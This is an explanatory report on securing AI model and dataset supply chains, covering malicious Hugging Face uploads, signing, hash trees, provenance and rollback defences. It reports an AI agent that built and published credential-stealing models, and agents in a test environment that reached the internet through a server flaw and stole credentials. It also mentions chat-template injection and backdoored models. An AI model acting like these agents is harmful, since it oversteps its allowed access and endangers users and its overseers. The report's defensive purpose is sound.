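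The script contained a function whose name suggested that it checked a file's integrity. Instead, it turned off certificate checking, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without an error message. Because the command came from another site, the attacker could change it at any time without changing the repository or its hashes.

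The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. An attacker who faked the likes probably faked many of the downloads too. Nobody has published a count of people who ran the script, so the number of victims could be very small. The fake popularity still mattered, because an engineer choosing between two similar repositories may well take the one with more downloads.

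### An AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November 2026, the software company JFrog found a new account that had published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model, with files built to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent made, uploaded and tested the model, though nobody has identified the person directing it.

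The agent had prepared the same theft in three ways. The model's configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two of its weight files were malicious pickles, and its chat template contained an attempted injection attack. Current default settings block all three. The Python files run only if the user turns on trust_remote_code, PyTorch has blocked such pickles by default since version 2.6, and the standard Hugging Face library restricts what templates can do. The attack would have worked on older installations, on servers that process templates without restrictions, and for users who had allowed remote code.

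Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It copied the machine's secrets to a public Hugging Face repository, where JFrog could read the agent's OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The places where stolen data would have arrived were empty, so there is no known victim. Although the agent exposed its own secrets, the attack itself was competent, and the whole attempt took less than a day.

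### Defences, from strongest to weakest

The strongest protection is to accept only formats that can't contain instructions. The email company can require safetensors for weights and a plain table for its 100,000 emails, so it has no reason to open a pickle from a stranger. If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it on a disposable machine and keep the safetensors copy. This rule would have kept out the pickles in JFrog's case and the programs that Mir2k attached to its models, but not the templates.

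The next defense is to refuse remote code, which means leaving trust_remote_code off, using a current version of PyTorch, and replacing a downloaded chat template with one that somebody at the company has read. If a model really needs its own code, an engineer should read the code and pin that version. For HDF5 files, Heber advises refusing external storage unless the application needs it, and being equally careful with links to other files and with plug-ins. These rules are weaker than a safe format because they depend on settings and on everyone following them. For example, an engineer who follows the instructions in a fake Privacy Filter undoes them on her machine.

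A company should therefore open outside files on an isolated machine or container with no credentials and no network access. Malicious code can still run there, but isolation limits what it can reach, and this helps even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

Removing credentials from the service that opens files is important. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the HDF5 file was so damaging because the service that opened it had passwords and tokens in its settings. Blocking the network would not have stopped that theft, since the service itself returned the stolen data as rows of a dataset. If the worker had held no secrets, the agents would have obtained its source code but no keys. They could still have used the template flaw, but would then have had to break out of the worker without stolen credentials.

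The malicious models that JFrog found sent stolen data to Hugging Face, a site that most AI companies allow. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model-loading servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. It is safer to copy the files to the worker first and then disconnect it from the network completely. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got online through an unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages.

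Scanning is the weakest of the four, because a scanner has to recognise the attack. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm about the Mir2k files. In one file, Mir2k had put about half a megabyte of filler after the malicious program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that scanners search for. Hugging Face gave no warning about the second model from JFrog's case, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine.

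Running a suspicious file to see what it does can also fail. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for a virtual machine or a debugger, which security analysts use to study malware. It also tried to disable two Windows features that security products rely on.

These cases show that scanners miss real attacks, but not how often. Measuring the miss rate would require a set of files known to be malicious, including the kinds that scanners overlook, but public reports mostly cover attacks that somebody eventually caught. False alarms are also a problem when so few models are malicious. If a scanner wrongly flagged one harmless repository in a thousand, a scan of all 3.27 million would produce about 3,270 false alarms alongside Düzgün's five real cases. Scanning is more useful to a company that downloads 20 models a year, because it could investigate every alarm.

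The scanner is also exposed to the malicious file. Heber advises that inspection tools list a file's outside references without opening them, since a scanner that follows them can leak private files, as Hugging Face's service did. The safest place to run the scanner is the same isolated worker.

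## How datasets and models are signed and verified

Opening a file on an isolated machine limits what malicious code can do, but it doesn't show whether the publisher released that file. A signature can show this. The one-byte dataset in the earlier example is simple to sign, but a real dataset may consist of thousands of files that people add to, correct and delete, and there may be no single machine that reads them all. Publishers therefore hash the files, put the hashes in a list and sign the list.

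### Signing many files at once

Suppose the university group splits its 100,000 emails into four files of 25,000 each, called shards, and adds a fifth file that explains the labels. It signs the dataset in four steps.

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of the file names with the hash of each.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key.
4. It publishes the manifest and the signature next to the dataset, whose files stay as they were.

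The manifest has to list each file's name with its hash. Suppose the group also publishes a file of deliberately mislabelled emails for testing error-checking tools. If the manifest contained only hashes, an attacker could swap the names of that file and one of the shards, and every hash would still be on the list.

The company that downloads the dataset makes three checks before using it.

1. *Identity.* Does the key belong to the university group? The company has to decide whose signature it expects beforehand, because an attacker can always sign with a key of his own.
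2. *Signature.* Is the signature on the manifest valid under that key?
3. *Files.* Does every file have the hash given in the manifest, with no file missing and none added?

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on hiding backdoors in the part of a language model that handles a stored memory table, includes a checker that rejects missing, added and modified files. Added files matter because a loading program may run a Python file or read a template that the publisher never listed. In a test on a full production model, the checker accepted the original and, after the researchers installed the backdoor, flagged exactly the six blocks of numbers they had changed. The attack did not change the memory table, so checking the table alone would not have detected it.

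According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), many publishers sign only a model's weights, since people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable. The attack in that paper works through a template, so a signature over the whole release would prevent it if the user checked the signature when running the model.

A missing signature must also count as a failure, because an attacker who can replace a model in storage can delete the signature stored beside it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes a check for KServe, a widely used system for running models, that blocks a model from starting if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. An attacker with access to the storage can therefore stop the model from starting, which the paper accepts as the right tradeoff. The proposal also includes a warning-only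 mode for companies that are still adding signatures to their older models, but this mode gives no protection against an attacker.

The same paper describes a rollback attack, in which the attacker serves an old release with its genuine signature. If the university group signed version 1, found 300 wrong labels and signed a corrected version 2, both signatures remain valid. The company can avoid the attack by checking the version number inside the signed manifest, or by accepting only one manifest hash. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend keeping a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. That registry would be a natural place to store the hashes.

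Checking a large model needn't take long. In the KServe tests, downloading a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes, and hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. The test machine's disk was fairly slow, so a single processor core could easily hash data as fast as the disk could read it. With much faster storage, the processor may become the bottleneck, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes moving the hashing to graphics processors.

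### Checking one shard without the others

A training cluster may give each machine a different shard. With a plain manifest, each machine needs the whole list of hashes to check the signature, even if it reads only one file. The list is small for four shards, but for a billion separately hashed records it would take up 32 gigabytes. A hash tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs until one is left. The publisher signs this last hash, called the root.

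A toy version can use small numbers. Let the four shards have fingerprints h₁ = 12, h₂ = 45, h₃ = 7 and h₄ = 88, and combine two fingerprints x and y with the rule

C(x, y) = (3x + 5y) mod 101

The publisher computes

h₁₂ = C(12, 45) = 261 mod 101 = 59

h₃₄ = C(7, 88) = 461 mod 101 = 57

root = C(59, 57) = 462 mod 101 = 58

and signs 58. A machine that reads only shard 3 receives that shard, the signed root and two helper values, h₄ = 88 and h₁₂ = 59. It hashes the shard and gets 7, then computes C(7, 88) = 57 and C(59, 57) = 58. This matches the signed root, so the shard is genuine. If somebody had altered the shard so that its fingerprint was 8, the machine would get C(8, 88) = 60 and then C(59, 60) = 73, and would reject it.

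An attacker could easily find other numbers that give 58 under this toy rule, so real trees use a function such as SHA-256 for every combination. They also mark the hashes of data differently from combined hashes. Otherwise, an attacker could present the pair h₁ and h₂ as a record with the fingerprint h₁₂.

The number of helper values grows very slowly, by one each time the number of items doubles.

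| Items in the dataset | Plain list of hashes | Helper values for checking one item |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 bytes | 64 bytes |
| 1 million | 32 megabytes | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 32 gigabytes | 960 bytes |

Updates are cheap too. If one record in a billion changes, the publisher recalculates about 30 combinations and signs the new root.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Whether the publisher signs a list or a root, the consumer needs to know whose key made the signature. In the traditional arrangement, the publisher keeps one private key for years. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists three variants for signing models. A raw key carries no name, so the consumer has to find out separately whose it is. A self-signed certificate includes a name, but only the publisher vouches for it, and many organisations' security policies discourage such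 certificates. A certificate from a certification authority includes a name that this outside body has checked. A careful publisher can keep the private key in a separate hardware device, which a common signing tool supports, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

Publishers often manage long-lived keys badly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined signatures on Maven Central, the main site for sharing Java software, where signing is mandatory. Only 72.9% of the signatures from 2023 were valid. The key had expired in 15.0% of cases, and the researchers couldn't find the public key in 7.3%. On PyPI, the Python equivalent, only 48.4% were valid. Problems with public keys caused more than 99% of the failures on both sites.

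The count slightly overstates the problem, because it includes keys that were valid at signing and expired later. But among the Maven files whose keys eventually expired, publishers signed 16.8% after the expiry date.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets users sign files without having to keep a key. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model.

1. The developer or the training job logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's normal login service, and receives a token that proves the login.
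2. Sigstore's certification authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a fresh public key to the login identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The training job signs the model, and a public transparency log records the signature and the certificate.
4. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the publisher uploads this proof and the certificate with the model.

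After signing, the publisher can throw away the private key because nobody needs it again. The certificate will have expired by the time most people download the model, but they can still verify the signature because the log shows that it was made while the certificate was valid.

The log is also a hash tree. If it contained four entries with the fingerprints used above, the proof for entry 3 would again be the values 88 and 59. The log's operator signs the root, and each new root has to extend the previous ones. Anyone who kept an old root can therefore detect whether the operator later removed or altered an entry.

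An insider with a valid login can still sign a model in the company's name. The log only ensures that the signing leaves a public entry, which the company will find if somebody there looks for unexpected signatures. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it says the log helps ensure that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them.

| | Long-lived key | Short-lived certificate |
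|---|---|---|
| What an attacker must obtain | The private key | The signer's login, or control of the training job |
| How the publisher discovers misuse | Somebody finds a forged file | Somebody monitoring the log finds an unexpected entry |
| What happens after a theft | The publisher revokes the key and hopes that users check | The publisher secures the account and warns users about the false entries |
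| Use on an isolated network | Works | Needs a private copy of the service |
| Privacy | Publisher need not announce each signing | Public log shows who signed and when |

Short-lived certificates seem better for most publishers, mainly because companies already protect logins with measures such as two-factor authentication and quickly notice when an employee can't log in, while an expired signing key can go unnoticed for years.

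Users still have to know which identity to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users verifying a Granite model to supply an IBM email address and the URL of IBM's own identity provider. The provider matters because a different one might authenticate somebody else under the same email address. An attacker can also get a valid certificate for a similar-looking address, so users should take the expected identity from IBM's website, not from the page where they found the model.

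### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A publisher produces one signature file for a whole release, which can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers (the files that define how a model splits text) and datasets. The signature file contains a list of all the files with their hashes, optional notes, and one signature over the list. OMS works with raw keys, self-signed certificates, an organisation's own certificate authority, or Sigstore.

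The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement, in the in-toto format, that identifies the files by their hashes. An envelope around it holds the signature. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle that *Sentry* also describes, adds the certificate or public key and any other material needed for the check. A consumer who has the bundle and the model can recompute the hashes without asking the publisher for anything else, but must still supply the identity they trust.

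Downloading a model with the version-control program Git adds bookkeeping files that the publisher never signed, and a strict check would reject them. IBM therefore instructs users to exclude two named items from the check. Excluding bookkeeping files is harmless, but an engineer who also excludes the chat template to avoid errors leaves it unverified, which signing the whole release was meant to prevent.

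So far, OMS suits models better than datasets. Maruseac and colleagues list datasets among the files a signature can cover, but Sigstore described datasets as a future extension when it announced version 1.0 of the signing tool in 2025. OMS also has no special way to record that one dataset is a corrected version of another, which matters for data that many people revise.

### What signed build provenance adds

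An OMS signature shows who approved a model. If the email company also wants to know how its engineers made the model, its training service can sign a provenance record for each model it produces.

SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is built, defines what such a record contains. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the identity of the system that did the work, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything that went in. For the email model, a record might look like this:

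| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Product | Hash of the finished email model |
| Builder | The company's training service |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the training script |
| Settings | Three passes through the data |
| Inputs | Dataset with root 58, hash of the starting model |

SLSA records use the in-toto format too. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* matches a statement to a file only by hash, so the record still applies if someone renames or moves the model.

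A company can use these records to reject any model that an engineer trained on a laptop instead of on the official service. The records are even more useful after an incident. If the university group discovers that shard 3 contained poisoned emails, the company can search for every model trained on root 58 and retrain those models, instead of relying on its engineers to remember which ones were affected. However, an attacker who controls the training service can sign false entries.

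*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that signed claims cover a model's origin and every transformation, and lets consumers decide which claims to require. A company that learns of a break-in at a supplier can therefore stop accepting that supplier's claims the same day, without waiting for anyone to revoke a certificate.

Every transformation needs a new signature because it changes the bytes. A model that one company trains, another fine-tunes and a third compresses has three sets of hashes and possibly three signers. Compression seems to be the most poorly documented of these steps. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of compressed models in the GGUF format, 198 of which contained suitable files, to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get the same file. Reproducing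 the file requires the original weights, the compression settings, any calibration data (statistics used to decide which weights need the most precision) and details of the software and computer used.

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information about how their models were compressed. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. The format has no field for the software version or the type of computer. Nineteen repositories gave the software version in the text of their model descriptions, and 18 of those came from two publishers who used a standard template. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a manifest of all these inputs, including the calibration data, which none of the specifications they examined requires.

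### Signing data that keep changing

A provenance record can point to a dataset by its root, but people keep revising datasets. To track these revisions, the May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners proposes that the creator sign the original, each reviser sign their changes, and the organisation that takes in the data add its own signature on arrival. Each revised item becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. All of this goes into an append-only record, where people can add entries but not edit or remove them.

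Suppose a reviewer at the company corrects a wrong label in shard 3, which changes the shard's fingerprint from 7 to 8 and the root from 58 to 73. A machine rejected this same change in the earlier example, but this time it is acceptable because the reviewer has signed the new root.

| Entry | Signer | Change | Root | Link to earlier entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | University group | Original release | 58 | None |
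| 2 | Company's intake service | Received and checked | 58 | Hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | Reviewer | Corrected one label in shard 3 | 73 | Hash of entry 2 |

Since each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can remove entry 2 without breaking the link from entry 3. But an attacker can remove entry 3, and the remaining two still form a valid record. The company can detect this only if somebody has kept the latest hash elsewhere. Under the guidance, no single party should be able to secretly manipulate the data, which also requires dividing control among several people. An administrator who controls the database, the signing keys and the only copy of the latest hash can rewrite the whole history and sign it again.

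The guidance calls for checking the database's certificate at each training run. A failed check aborts the run and triggers an audit of the whole database. Read literally, this would miss most tampering, because a certificate only identifies who holds a key and stays valid when someone changes a label. To catch such changes, the training job has to verify the signature on the latest root hash, then hash the data it reads and check the result against that root.

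Some datasets change daily. The email company, for example, might receive 2,000 reported emails a day. It can put each day's emails in a new shard and sign a new root every night, which makes 365 signatures a year. The old shards don't need new signatures, but the training job should still check those shards when it reads them.

Deciding who should sign is harder. Under the guidance, the person who made the change should sign it, but nobody reads 2,000 emails every night, so a program will have to sign them. Its signature shows that the emails arrived through the normal route and haven't changed since. If a fraudster reports ten of his own emails as harmless, the program will sign those too.

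Aborting training when verification fails is also a problem for a model that needs daily training. An attacker who can change one byte in storage could stop every run, and a full audit might take longer than a day, although the hash tree speeds it up by showing which shard has changed. The company could meanwhile train on the last version of the data that passed, but then the attacker can keep the model out of date, which helps if they have a new kind of fraud. For a fraud filter, training on data that is a day or two old is probably still better than training on altered data.

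*Data that must be deleted.* NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database "where feasible" and acknowledge that organisations may need to delete old material. They don't explain how to do both. One solution is to keep only hashes in the permanent record and store the emails separately. If the company has to erase all of shard 3, it deletes the emails but keeps their hash, 7. It can still check the other shards against root 58, because the tree uses shard 3's hash rather than its emails. Erasing single emails in the same way requires a tree with one entry per email, which would have 17 levels for 100,000 emails.

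Anyone who has a copy of a deleted email can hash it and compare the result with the leftover hash to confirm that the email was in the dataset. If the email was short and predictable, even someone without a copy can try hashing many guesses. The company can prevent this by adding a random number to each email before hashing it, then erasing the number along with the email. It also has to erase the email from its backups. This conflicts with the advice to keep backups that even an administrator cannot modify, unless those backups expire after a fixed time. None of these steps changes models that have already learned from the email.

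Deletion has a cost for security too, since the company can't search deleted emails again when better tools for detecting poison appear.

### Who signs, and who checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. Another NVIDIA page describes full coverage as an eventual goal, perhaps because the page is older or because it includes other companies' models in the catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore.

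Hugging Face matters more because it hosts millions of repositories, but the best figures on signing there are old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* examined 2.02 million commits, or saved changes, that users made to about 100,000 of its model repositories in 2023. Only about 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those signatures as valid, or one for every 6,800 commits. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys and declined to share them, so the researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, and outsiders couldn't check for themselves which signatures were valid.

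These figures describe Git signatures, which predate OMS, and there seems to be no comparable public count of OMS signatures. The share of signed models has probably grown since 2023, but it would have to grow a great deal before a typical download from Hugging Face was signed.

The study also suggests that publishers sign more when the site hosting their files requires or encourages it. In 2023, publishers signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, the only site that required signatures, compared with 1.0% on Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, and 0.2% on PyPI. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest supply-chain attacks ever, had no discernible effect on signing at any of the sites, but small changes by the sites seemed to affect it. Signing fell on PyPI after it removed parts of its website that encouraged signatures, and rose on Docker Hub after it began to show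 more information about where software came from.

These are correlations, and the sites differ in other ways, but the gap between 97.1% and 1.0% is so large that requiring signatures on Hugging Face would very likely do more than further warnings about attacks. It wouldn't solve everything, since only about 71% of the Maven files had a valid signature (0.971 × 0.729).

Sigstore has suggested that hubs could check signatures at upload, show the result on the model's page, and sign any model that arrives without a signature. This would quickly increase the number of signed models. But a hub's signature on a model someone else uploaded shows only what the hub received, and the result shown on the page offers little assurance if intruders have taken over the hub.

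Signatures also protect only the users who check them. There seem to be no public figures on how many do, but the available evidence suggests that few do. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but users have to verify the signature separately with another tool.

More than a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central were invalid in 2023, and the rate had not changed noticeably since 2015. This is indirect evidence that few developers check signatures and refuse files that fail, because publishers would otherwise have received complaints and fixed their keys.

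Software that runs models could check signatures for users. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies OMS signatures before a model starts, but only for workloads an administrator has marked. The KServe proposal would put the check in the component that downloads the model, so that the check covers every byte. In July 2026 this was still a design under review, and its author, who also wrote the paper about it, had measured the overhead of hashing but not of verifying signatures.

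### Quantum-resistant signatures

For quantum-resistant signatures, the May 2025 guidance cites two NIST standards from 2024, SLH-DSA and ML-DSA, the second of which relies on mathematical structures called lattices. Without quantum-resistant signatures, someone with a large enough quantum computer could work out the university group's private key from its public key and sign a poisoned dataset in the group's name.

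A future computer that can forge signatures is a risk for datasets because they stay in use for a long time. Researchers were still downloading the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions in 2023. Once such a computer exists, an ordinary signature dated 2026 will prove very little, because somebody could have made it later and backdated it. This may seem less urgent than protecting secret data, which an attacker can record now and decrypt later, because nobody can forge a signature this way until the computer exists.

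A transparency log can keep old signatures useful as evidence, because hash functions resist quantum computers much better than widely used signature schemes do. A log entry remains good evidence if the log recorded the signature before anyone could forge it and the operator re-signed the log's root with a quantum-resistant method in time.

The guidance sets no deadline for the change. A developer can estimate one with a simple rule. Let x be the number of years people will rely on a signature, y the years it takes to replace the signing tools, and z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. The developer is already late if

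x + y > z

If a dataset will be used for ten years and replacing its signature scheme takes three, the developer is safe only if no quantum computer that can break the current scheme appears within 13 years. Nobody knows when one will appear, so it makes sense to start with the data and models that will be in use longest.

Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary signature takes 64 bytes and a quantum-resistant one about 3,300. If a publisher signs a billion records separately, the signatures take up 64 gigabytes with the ordinary method and 3.3 terabytes with the quantum-resistant one. If the publisher instead builds a hash tree and signs only the root, one 3,300-byte signature is enough, and anyone can check a record with 960 bytes of helper values. Changing the signature method then means re-signing one root instead of a billion records.

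Network devices are harder to change. A firewall typically checks the manufacturer's signature before it installs new software, using a method built into its current software. The manufacturer can add a quantum-resistant method through an update, but a device past its end of support will never receive that update. An attacker who recovered the manufacturer's old key with a quantum computer could sign a malicious update that every such device would accept, and the owners' only remedy would be to replace the devices.

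## What a valid signature leaves unproved

An attacker can get a valid signature on a malicious file without a quantum computer, either by tampering with the file before the publisher signs it or by taking over the signing system. An attacker who can do neither may still find users who check signatures badly or not at all.

According to the March 2026 guide from NCSC-NZ and its partners, a signature does not reveal changes made before publication. The guide covers the other weaknesses in less detail, but several of them led to incidents in 2026.

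### Bad content before signing

NCSC-NZ and its partners describe a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it. They don't name the library or say whether its publisher signed it. A checksum of the published package would have matched, because the published package was the malicious one. A signature would have helped only if the attackers could not make the publisher's systems sign their version.

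The remedy is to examine the content. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend scanning software for malware and testing how it behaves, though some backdoors pass every test. They also expect better provenance records to help, because these would list every change to a dataset since its creation. For the fraud emails, such a record might show that one labeller added 250 of them in one afternoon, so a reviewer would know which emails to check first. The reviewer would still have to recognise that the labels were false.

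### A build system that signed the attacker's work

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. In six minutes on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript software (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). The malicious versions carried genuine, signed build provenance.

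*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the project behind the SLSA provenance framework, explains how the attacker did this. TanStack used GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs a project's test and release jobs.

1. One of TanStack's test jobs ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own permissions. The attacker proposed a change that contained malicious code.
2. The code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different jobs share to save time. The release job later loaded them.
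3. During the release job, the planted code copied the job's login token from memory. The attacker used the token to sign packages and publish them directly to npm.

The attacker did not modify the release job's instructions, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and GitHub's build service, so a user could have checked all three and found nothing wrong.

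Several reports described the packages as having SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the provenance record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another. No build may plant files in another's cache, influence a later build or reach the signing secrets, and the TanStack attack did all three.

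SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on a shared cache. Even at Level 3, outsiders' code could still have run with TanStack's permissions and stolen other credentials. GitHub's current route to Level 3 also has projects call a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, so the projects' users have to trust whoever controls that procedure. An isolated build service will also build malicious source code if an attacker gets it into the repository, so the current SLSA version can also record whether a change went through the required review.

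An alert for any package published by a failed job is a much simpler control that would have helped here. Both release jobs that published malicious packages failed because a test caught a problem, but by then the packages were already on npm. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have revealed the attack within minutes. All 84 versions were out in six minutes, so the alert would probably have come too late to prevent publication, but it could have shortened the time in which people installed them.

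An independent party could also build the same source code on its own machines. The poisoned cache would not exist there, so the result would differ from the package on npm. This comparison works only if a clean build produces the same bytes every time. It is hard to use for compressed AI models for now, because their publishers rarely record enough detail to repeat the compression.

### Signing keys within reach of malware

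In late March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of a lead maintainer of Axios and published malicious versions of the JavaScript library, which has more than 100 million downloads a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that security experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

One of the affected systems was the job that signs OpenAI's Mac applications. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios on 31 March while it had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but it replaced the certificate anyway.

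Getting a new certificate doesn't stop a thief from signing software with the old one. To prevent that, OpenAI had to revoke the old certificate, which makes Macs refuse any software signed with it, genuine or forged. Programs that customers hadn't updated might therefore stop opening. OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April and set the revocation for 8 May.

To cover those four weeks, OpenAI relied on notarization, in which Apple checks a new program and approves it for distribution. OpenAI stopped new notarizations under the old certificate, so a Mac would block a forged application unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed all past notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

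The delay was reasonable because the evidence of theft was weak and notarization provided a second layer of protection. Datasets and model files usually have no equivalent. If the university group's key leaked, the group would have to either revoke it at once, which would stop some customers' training runs, or leave customers exposed to forgeries.

Even with the delay, revocation seems to have surprised some people. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complains of finding Codex in the Trash, and an Apple support engineer replies with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

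On 13 May, five days after the revocation date, OpenAI announced that it was replacing certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the TanStack malware had infected two employees' computers and stolen some credentials from code repositories they could access. Those repositories contained signing certificates for several platforms. OpenAI does not say whether the attackers obtained any of the certificates, but it found no sign that anyone had misused them. It scheduled the second revocation for 12 June.

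Anyone who can read a code repository can copy a key stored in it, and so can any malware on their computers. A hardware device that signs on request without releasing the key would have prevented such a theft. It would help less against malware inside the signing job, because the malware could use the device to sign a malicious program. Short-lived certificates don't solve this either, since the TanStack attacker needed the stolen token for only a few minutes.

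Malware is therefore best kept out of the signing job. OpenAI traced the Axios incident to two mistakes in the job's settings. The job identified an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code, instead of by the hash of one exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks recently published packages.

There is some evidence that even a short wait helps. In the same wave as the TanStack attack, attackers published malicious versions of software from the French AI developer Mistral on npm and PyPI. According to Mistral (2026), each site removed them after roughly three hours, so a user who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. OpenAI was introducing a setting that enforces such a wait when the TanStack attack happened, but the two infected computers didn't have it yet.

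Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through. Waiting works only when somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, which is likely for malware that steals passwords but much less likely for 250 false labels in a dataset.

Certificate replacements also affect companies whose Macs run only approved applications. OpenAI tells these companies that a rule based on its Apple team number still works after the change, but a rule based on the certificate's fingerprint needs updating. The team number is more convenient, but until the old certificate is revoked, that rule would also accept a program that a thief signed with it. With a fingerprint rule, the company can stop accepting the old certificate the same day.

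### A genuine signature from the wrong publisher

Anyone can sign a file under a name they control. Open-OSS, the account behind the fake Privacy Filter, could have signed its repository, and the signature would have been valid for that account. A user who saw only the word "verified" might not have noticed that the signer wasn't OpenAI.

The same trick works with web addresses. Mistral lists the network addresses linked to the May attack so that customers can search their logs for them. One is a domain that joins "git" and "tanstack" with a hyphen, which an engineer could easily mistake for TanStack's own. Whoever controlled that domain could have obtained a genuine certificate for it.

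Build provenance can expose a look-alike package if the user checks the provenance against the right repository. According to SLSA, an attacker who registers such a package can't produce provenance from the genuine project's source code. The attacker could still produce valid provenance from another repository, so a tool that accepts any valid provenance will accept the look-alike package.

The user also has to find out which repository is the right one, and a search engine may lead her to the impostor's page. A company can reduce this risk by having one person confirm each supplier's identity through a separate channel and add the supplier to a list of approved signers. Engineers then don't have to judge a name for each download, but a mistake in the list would affect everyone who uses it.

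### Old versions with valid signatures

In a rollback attack, an attacker replaces software with an older version whose signature is still genuine. Ivanov (2025), of the firmware security company Binarly, reports in *Broken Trust* that this was possible on a Supermicro server board. The board accepted version 01.02.33 of its remote-management controller's software as a replacement for the newer 01.04.15, so an attacker with administrator access could bring back flaws that Supermicro had already fixed.

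Rollback protection prevents this by having the consumer remember the highest version it has accepted, v_last. It accepts a new file with version number v only if

v ≥ v_last

Customers can guard against old releases by rejecting any version older than the newest one they have seen. The version number must be part of the signed data, or an attacker could change it. This check doesn't help a new customer, who has no earlier version to compare against. It also fails if an attacker blocks every update, because the customer then never learns that a newer version exists.

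Freshness checks cover both cases. The publisher regularly signs a short statement such as "the latest version is 2, and this statement expires at noon on Friday". If the statement gives the latest version as v_latest and its expiry time as t_exp, a consumer at time t accepts a file only if

v = v_latest and t < t_exp

Suppose the university group signs such a statement every day, each valid for 48 hours. An attacker can replay the last statement signed before a correction, but the company's checker will reject it once its 48 hours are up. The company then knows that something is wrong, even if it can't yet get the corrected version. The checker needs an accurate clock, because an attacker who could set it back could make an expired statement look current.

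A shorter validity period gives the attacker less time, but even a brief failure at the publisher would then stop every customer. The publisher also needs a key on an online machine to sign the daily statements, where intruders can reach it more easily. It should therefore use a separate key that customers don't accept for datasets, so that someone who stole it could hide a new version but not forge one.

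Rollback protection can stop a company from going back to an older version of a model, which it may have good reason to do if version 2 catches less fraud than version 1. The publisher can allow this by releasing the version 1 files again as version 3.

### A verifier that checked the wrong bytes

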